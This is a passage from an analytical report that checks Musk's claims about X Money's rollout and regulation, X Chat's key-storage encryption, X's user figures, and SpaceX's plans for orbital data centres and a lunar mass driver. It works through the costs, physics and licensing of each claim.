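These licences aren't valid outside the US. X would need permission from regulators in countries such as Britain, India and Japan, and usually a local bank or payments partner. It would also have to follow each country's rules on checking identities and preventing money laundering. The European Union is the main shortcut, because a payments licence from one member country is valid in the others. Foreign companies have had similar trouble entering the US. The Next Web cites Bunq, a Dutch bank that has spent years trying to expand there.

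When X opened X Money in July, it gave no date for a launch abroad, according to Pulse 2.0's *X Money Launches For U.S. Premium Subscribers With Up To 6% APY*. In November it began testing transfers from X Money to personal bank accounts in 27 countries and territories, including Canada, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *X Money Beta Offers Bank Wires to 27 Countries and Territories* gives the fee as $1.65 plus 0.65% of the amount, or $8.15 to send $1,000, and the daily limit as $15,000.

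This is useful for Americans with family abroad, but it does not let people in those countries open accounts. Musk's second promise, a launch to all X users worldwide, was therefore still unmet in early December. He had set no deadline, and nothing X has announced suggests that a worldwide launch is close.

### Senator Warren's questions

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Musk on 14 April with 13 questions and asked for answers within a week. She argued that his record at X raised concerns about how he would run a financial service. X had reportedly let people under US sanctions, including members of Hezbollah and the Houthis, pay for verification badges, and some verified accounts had defrauded other users.

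The launch settled some of Warren's simpler questions. X Money used Cross River, offered 6%, and started without cryptocurrency. Warren had worried that X would issue a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. She said a 2025 law let private companies like X do this without some of the approvals that public companies need.

X can point to its security features against fraud. Customers sign in with passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on their own device, and can set transaction limits. Passkeys are a good defence against password theft but do much less against the scams Warren described, in which a criminal with a convincing account persuades someone to send money willingly.

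Warren also objected to X Money's choice of bank, Cross River. The FDIC had taken action against the bank in 2018 for unfair and deceptive practices, and again in 2023 over its compliance with fair lending rules. The 2023 order barred Cross River from taking on new partners without the FDIC's approval, according to The Next Web, which found no public record that the order had ended. If it was still in force, Cross River needed that approval to work with X Money.

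Her most serious complaint was about who would supervise the service. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule that would have let it supervise large payment apps. In February 2025 Musk, who was then advising President Trump on cutting the government, posted "CFPB RIP". The bureau's acting director then closed its headquarters and tried to dismiss almost 90% of its staff. *X Money Is Live* (Jones, 2026) described the bureau as a regulator that "no longer meaningfully exists".

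Musk had a conflict of interest whether or not he had X Money in mind, because he helped weaken an agency that would have supervised his own product. State regulators and the FDIC still have power over X and Cross River, but they do not fully replace a national agency whose main job is to protect consumers.

After the launch, customers were more worried about losing access to their money. Under X's rules, a user suspended for breaking its policies on child safety or on violent and hateful groups also loses X Money, and X will mail a cheque for the remaining balance. X responded that a user suspended for any other reason can keep using their X Money account "with no interruption", 9to5Mac reported in August.

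The Next Web wrote that no ordinary bank has such a rule. Banks do close accounts over reputational worries, though, sometimes without explanation, and X has at least published its reasons. But X leaves the decision to its moderators, who can be wrong. A customer whose wages go into the account could then have to wait for a cheque while the rent is due.

### X Chat

Musk also promised a separate X Chat app "in the next few months", for people who want to send messages without using the rest of X. He said it would have video calls for groups and desktop sharing, and no "hooks for advertising". He promised to publish the source code in the same period, so that outsiders could look for vulnerabilities. (The transcript calls the service "Grok Chat" in two places, almost certainly by mistake.)

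The app made quick progress at first. In early March, X designer Michael Boswell announced that his team had been building it for iPhones "for the past few months" and was opening it to 1,000 testers, according to Finviz. The app was therefore already in development when Musk described it, so his timeline for it was much safer than his forecasts for Grok. However, a test with 1,000 people is still well short of the public release he promised.

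Musk's description of X Chat as "fully encrypted" needs qualification. In end-to-end encryption, each user has a private key, which is needed to read the messages sent to that user. Signal, the best-known secure messaging app, keeps the key on the user's phone. X chose to store users' keys on its servers, protected by a four-digit PIN, so that people could read their messages on a new phone.

Matthew Garrett, a security researcher, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticised this design in 2025, when X Chat was still only part of the main app. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, and a computer can try them all quickly. X said it used special hardware that can block repeated guesses, but outsiders could not confirm this. X Chat also lacked forward secrecy, a method of changing keys so often that a stolen one does not unlock old conversations.

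X can reasonably defend this design, because people lose phones and would be annoyed to lose years of messages with them. Other messaging services also offer backups of keys or messages. But the design requires users to trust X in a way that end-to-end encryption is supposed to make unnecessary.

Publishing the app's code would let researchers check how it creates keys and encrypts messages, but they still couldn't see what X's servers do with the stored keys. For that, X would need to let independent auditors inspect the servers and hardware.

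### X's users and subscribers

Musk expected a large audience for both services, with X growing from about 600 million monthly users to "well over a billion daily active users".

The 600 million figure dates back to at least early 2025, when Ryan McInerney, Visa's chief executive, spoke of "the 600 million or so active monthly users of X", according to Fortune. If both figures are right, X's monthly audience did not grow noticeably in the year before the meeting. McInerney was presumably repeating what X had told him, so his statement does not confirm the number.

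That is hard to reconcile with what the speaker from X, who appears in the transcript as Nikita, told the meeting. He said that first-time downloads were "up over 50% every month" and that X was growing like an early-stage product. Growth of 50% from each month to the next would multiply downloads by about 130 in a year, so he almost certainly meant that each month's downloads were 50% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Even then, unless Musk was using an old figure, many of the new users must have left or replaced others who left.

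Nikita also said that new users were spending 55% more time in the app per day than six months before, and that January had been X's best month ever for engagement. Both could be true even if the number of users had not grown, because existing users may have been more active.

The billion dollars in subscriptions was annual recurring revenue, which usually means the latest month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve. Nikita said X had "just crossed" a billion after a big sales push over the holidays. X therefore probably collected less than that from subscriptions in 2025, and some of the new subscribers may have left when their discounts ended.

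The billion-dollar figure is plausible, and it allows a rough estimate of how many people could use X Money at launch. That revenue would take about 12 million subscribers, or 2% of X's monthly users, if they all paid $84 a year for Premium, and 2.5 million if they all paid $395 for Premium+. Discounts and the cheaper Basic tier would raise the number of subscribers, but in July X Money was closed to Basic subscribers and to anyone outside the US. The launch was therefore probably open to fewer than one in fifty of the users Musk had promised to reach.

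## Data centres in orbit and a factory on the moon

Musk ended the meeting by explaining why he had combined SpaceX and xAI. xAI's stated goal is to understand the universe, and he argued that people can learn only so much from telescopes and particle colliders on Earth, so eventually they have to go out and explore space. When SpaceX bought xAI, he had given the more practical reason that AI could not keep growing on Earth alone.

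The two reasons have little to do with each other. People could use a data centre in orbit to answer the same questions as one in Memphis, and they could visit other planets without it. Money is the more likely link, because AI could bring in far more than Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk used to say that Starlink would help pay for people to reach Mars, as The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* recalls.

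Musk's plan had three steps. SpaceX would first launch orbital data centres with 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing power a year, then perhaps a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year. To go beyond that, it would build satellites on the moon and send them into space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher. AI data centres in the United States used about 4 gigawatts in 2024, and a Deloitte study cited by The Space Review projected that they would use 123 gigawatts by 2035, about as much as Musk proposed to launch every year in the first step.

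He gave no date for any of these steps. Conger and Mac noted that he did not explain how the lunar factory could be built.

### Musk's energy figures

Musk said that using a millionth of the sun's energy would mean using a million times as much as civilisation does now. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the true figure is about 20 million times, and the error doesn't weaken his argument because he understated the amount.

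He also said that civilisation uses about 1% of the Earth's potential energy. If he meant the sunlight that reaches the planet, about 174,000 terawatts, the share is closer to 0.01%. That weakens his case, because the Earth is then far from running out of energy. The shortage is of power stations, grid connections and permits. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, makes this better argument, noting that American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023.

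Musk gave inconsistent figures for the moon. He said it would allow SpaceX to go "several orders of magnitude" beyond a terawatt a year, then put the result at "1,000 gigawatts or more per year", which is a terawatt. Gizmodo's separate transcript matches the software-generated one, so he almost certainly did say gigawatts. His memo of 2 February announcing the purchase of xAI, quoted in The Space Review, gives 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, so he probably meant terawatts.

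Even at 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching a millionth of the sun's output would take 380,000 years, assuming no satellite ever wore out. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take about 19 years. The long-term vision therefore depends on lunar factories that build more lunar factories, which Musk did not discuss.

### A million tonnes a year

The prospectus assumes that each tonne of satellite will carry over 100 kilowatts of computing power. At exactly 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 100 watts per kilogram, 100 gigawatts weighs a million tonnes. SpaceX designed the current version of Starship, its largest rocket, to carry 100 tonnes per flight, which gives these totals:

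| Computing power launched per year | Mass (tonnes) | Starship flights per year | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 1 million | 10,000 | 27 |
| 200 gigawatts | 2 million | 20,000 | 55 |
| 1 terawatt | 10 million | 100,000 | 274 |

Musk assumed 200 tons per flight in his memo, according to Exterra JSC's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build Space-Based AI Data Centers*. That payload would halve the number of flights, and SpaceX is designing later versions of Starship to carry it. By the end of March 2026, the company had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total. The smallest target in the table would require 135 times that much every year.

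The assumed weight also looks optimistic. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips on Earth draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or roughly 88 watts per kilogram, not counting solar panels, radiators or thrusters, though a satellite could do without much of the rack's steel. If SpaceX managed only 50 watts per kilogram, it would need twice as many flights.

### Heat, radiation and repair

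Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains that orbital data centres need no cooling water because space is so cold, but a vacuum is also an excellent insulator. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light.

The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. A good radiator at 60°C gives off about 630 watts per square metre from each side. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips would therefore need a two-sided panel of about 80 square metres, or somewhat more to offset the heat it absorbs from the sun and the Earth. A radiator at 90°C could be almost 30% smaller, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

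The same satellite would need about 300 square metres of solar panels, if the panels converted a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. The radiator is large but smaller than the solar array, so cooling is more a problem of weight than a reason the idea can't work. SpaceX also has to move heat from thousands of tiny hot spots to the radiator, usually by pumping liquid through pipes, and a leak could disable the satellite.

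Radiation is a separate problem. Fast-moving particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and over years they damage the chip itself. Google, which has its own orbital project, Suncatcher, tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam in 2025. The memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose Google expected the chip to receive over five years in orbit behind shielding. That is encouraging for SpaceX, although some of its satellites would fly higher than Google's, where radiation is stronger.

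Technicians can't go and replace a faulty chip in orbit. In its prospectus, SpaceX proposes running the hardware hard on Earth first, so that weak parts fail before launch, and moving work from broken satellites to healthy ones. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 77% would still be working after five years. The chips would be out of date by then anyway, so repair is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

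Orbital data centres would suit some kinds of work much better than others, and the prospectus gives inference, the running of finished models, as its example. Each satellite could answer users' questions more or less on its own. Training requires chips to stay in step, which would be much harder across satellites several kilometres apart than in one building in Memphis.

### What launch would have to cost

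Musk estimated in his memo that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", or between February 2028 and February 2029. The next month, SpaceX told regulators in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that orbital data centres were already the "most cost-effective" way to build computing infrastructure, though the passage contains no cost figures.

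A rough calculation shows what the claim would require. One gigawatt of computing in orbit weighs 10,000 tonnes at SpaceX's ratio. On Earth, running it for five years at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $2.6 billion in electricity. In orbit the sunlight is free, but SpaceX has to launch the satellites:

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost to launch one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $2,700 (Falcon 9 in 2010, according to NASA) | $27 billion |
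| $260 (equal to the electricity bill) | $2.6 billion |
| $185 (SpaceX's aim for Starship) | $1.85 billion |

The last price is 99% below the prospectus's historical average of $18,500. If Starship achieved it, the launch would cost $750 million less than five years of electricity. SpaceX would also save on land and buildings, but it would have to pay for the solar panels, the radiators and the rest of the satellite. The chips would cost about the same in either place, tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, so even in a good case free sunlight would make only a small difference to the total.

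Google gave a similar threshold in 2025, estimating that the cost of orbital data centres could become comparable with the energy costs of those on Earth if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram. It thought this possible by the mid-2030s, at least six years later than Musk's estimate.

The stronger argument for orbit is speed. The prospectus says building a 100-megawatt data centre typically takes about two years, and chips lose value while they sit without power. A satellite needs no grid connection, and its solar panels produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as panels on the ground because they are in sunlight almost all the time. That figure is reasonable for the right orbit. But xAI already builds data centres unusually fast, so it has less to gain from avoiding these delays than its rivals.

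### A million satellites in shared orbits

On 30 January, three days before announcing its purchase of xAI, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites' radio frequencies, to launch up to one million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gave 6 March as the deadline for comments. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, objected that the plan was speculative and that a "wall of satellites" would get in the way of other companies' launches.

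SpaceX replied that its system would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbit, and the arithmetic is right. But volume is a poor measure of the danger, because a dead satellite at the wrong height can pass through those tubes many times a day.

In the sample layout in SpaceX's reply, about half the satellites would travel in single-file rings of more than 11,000 each. In a ring about 725 kilometres up, they would be 4 kilometres apart and moving at 7.5 kilometres a second, so one would pass any given point roughly every half second. The collision risk comes from objects crossing the ring, since the satellites within it all move in the same direction at the same speed and should rarely threaten each other.

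SpaceX has the best record in the industry for avoiding such collisions. It said in March that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. At that rate, about 100 of a million satellites would be dead. Most Starlink satellites fly low enough for the thin upper atmosphere to bring down a dead one within a few years, but one at 1,000 kilometres could stay up for centuries. SpaceX promised to test satellites at low altitude first and said it was working on ways to reduce the danger from those that fail higher up.

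Satellites that work as planned also have to come down. If a million satellites each lasted five years, about 550 would burn up in the atmosphere every day. Scientists don't yet know much about how the resulting metal particles affect the atmosphere. SpaceX said it would start with far fewer satellites, measure the effects and adjust before expanding.

Astronomers worry about reflected sunlight and heat from the satellites. SpaceX aims to keep them too faint for most people to see without a telescope, but no rule requires this. When the FCC approved the plan, it decided that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and pointed out that no other licensing agency could consider these concerns.

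### The lunar factory and the mass driver

A mass driver is a long track of electromagnets that speeds up a load and lets it go at the end. It would work far better on the moon than on Earth because the moon has weaker gravity and no air to slow the load down or burn it up. Gerard K. O'Neill and other advocates of space colonies proposed launching lunar materials this way half a century ago, and The Space Review wrote that the picture Musk showed looked much like theirs.

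To leave the moon for good, a satellite has to reach about 2.4 kilometres a second. If the track pushed it at 100 times Earth's gravity (981 metres per second squared), the length would be

2,400² ÷ (2 × 981) ≈ 2,900 metres

The ride would last under two and a half seconds. A track of that length is conceivable, but a one-tonne satellite would have to withstand a force equal to the weight of 100 tonnes on Earth, which would strain its folded solar panels. Reducing the acceleration to 10 times Earth's gravity would require a 29-kilometre track.

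Each one-tonne launch would take 2.9 billion joules, or about 800 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity is cheap, but delivering it in so short a time requires an average of 1.2 gigawatts, more than all of Colossus 2 was drawing in November. The base would need to store energy between launches. Launching a terawatt of computing a year would mean launching one of these satellites about every three seconds, so Musk's description of them going "shoom, shoom", one after the other, was fairly accurate.

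The factory would be much harder to build than the track. Quartz pointed out that a "factory on the moon" could be anything from a small shed for assembling imported parts to a full industry that mines, refines, manufactures and repairs. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX planned something in between. The factory would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and make most of each satellite from them, while the chips and some other materials would come from Earth.

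Importing the chips makes sense because they are light and extremely difficult to make, but it also limits what the moon can add. Terafab, the chip-making project SpaceX is developing with Tesla and Intel, has a long-term goal of producing one terawatt of computing hardware a year. The memo's lunar target would use 500 to 1,000 times that. Each year's satellites would weigh up to 10 billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel output. Unless chip production grew enormously, SpaceX would not need the moon, because it could launch everything it had chips for from Earth, at least if its terawatt-a-year goal is realistic.

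Musk had turned to the moon only recently. On 8 February, two days before the meeting, he wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" there, which it could "potentially" achieve in less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. One advantage is that SpaceX can launch to the moon every 10 days, but to Mars only when the planets align every 26 months. Two former SpaceX executives told Conger and Mac that the moon had never been a main focus for the company.

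Robert Zubrin, a leading advocate of settling Mars, called the change "a huge mistake", according to The Space Review. He argued that the moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city, and he doubted that data centres in orbit or on the moon could compete with those on Earth. He was always likely to object, given his long commitment to Mars, but his point about resources is serious. Musk's forecasts for Mars have been unreliable. In 2016 he said SpaceX would send its first cargo there by 2018, and it has yet to do so.

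### The licence, Starship and the prospectus by December 2026

The FCC approved the orbital data centres, now called Starmind, on 25 November. It was the first American authorisation of its kind, though EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reported that the agency attached conditions and deferred part of the application. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

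The licence requires SpaceX to launch only one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If each satellite carried 100 kilowatts of chips, the full million would provide 100 gigawatts. Musk had told xAI's staff that SpaceX would launch at least that much every year.

SpaceX expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028", according to the prospectus. Musk told employees in Texas that the design was "actually much simpler than a Starlink satellite" and would use Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to a profile published with *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*. Starcloud, a start-up, has already tried the basic idea on a tiny scale, putting a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. SpacePolicyOnline cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of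 them American, but only SpaceX had FCC approval.

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, on its 14th test flight, and released working Starlink satellites. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reported that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. SpaceX cut the mission short after almost two orbits. The company had promised in its prospectus to make a first delivery to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it met that target.

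The next flight, in mid-November, carried 26 more Starlink satellites. SpaceX planned to recover both stages, but a fault forced the booster down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of back at its launch tower, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026). Recovery matters to the data centres because, according to the prospectus, they "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Starship had reached orbit only twice, while the table of launches is based on 27 flights a day.

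SpaceX was more cautious with investors than Musk was in public. In January he had called AI in space a "no-brainer". The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that an April draft of the company's prospectus warned that its orbital and lunar projects relied on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that SpaceX privately doubted the plan. It also doesn't quite support the headline of The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, because an orbital data centre could work and still cost more than one on the ground.
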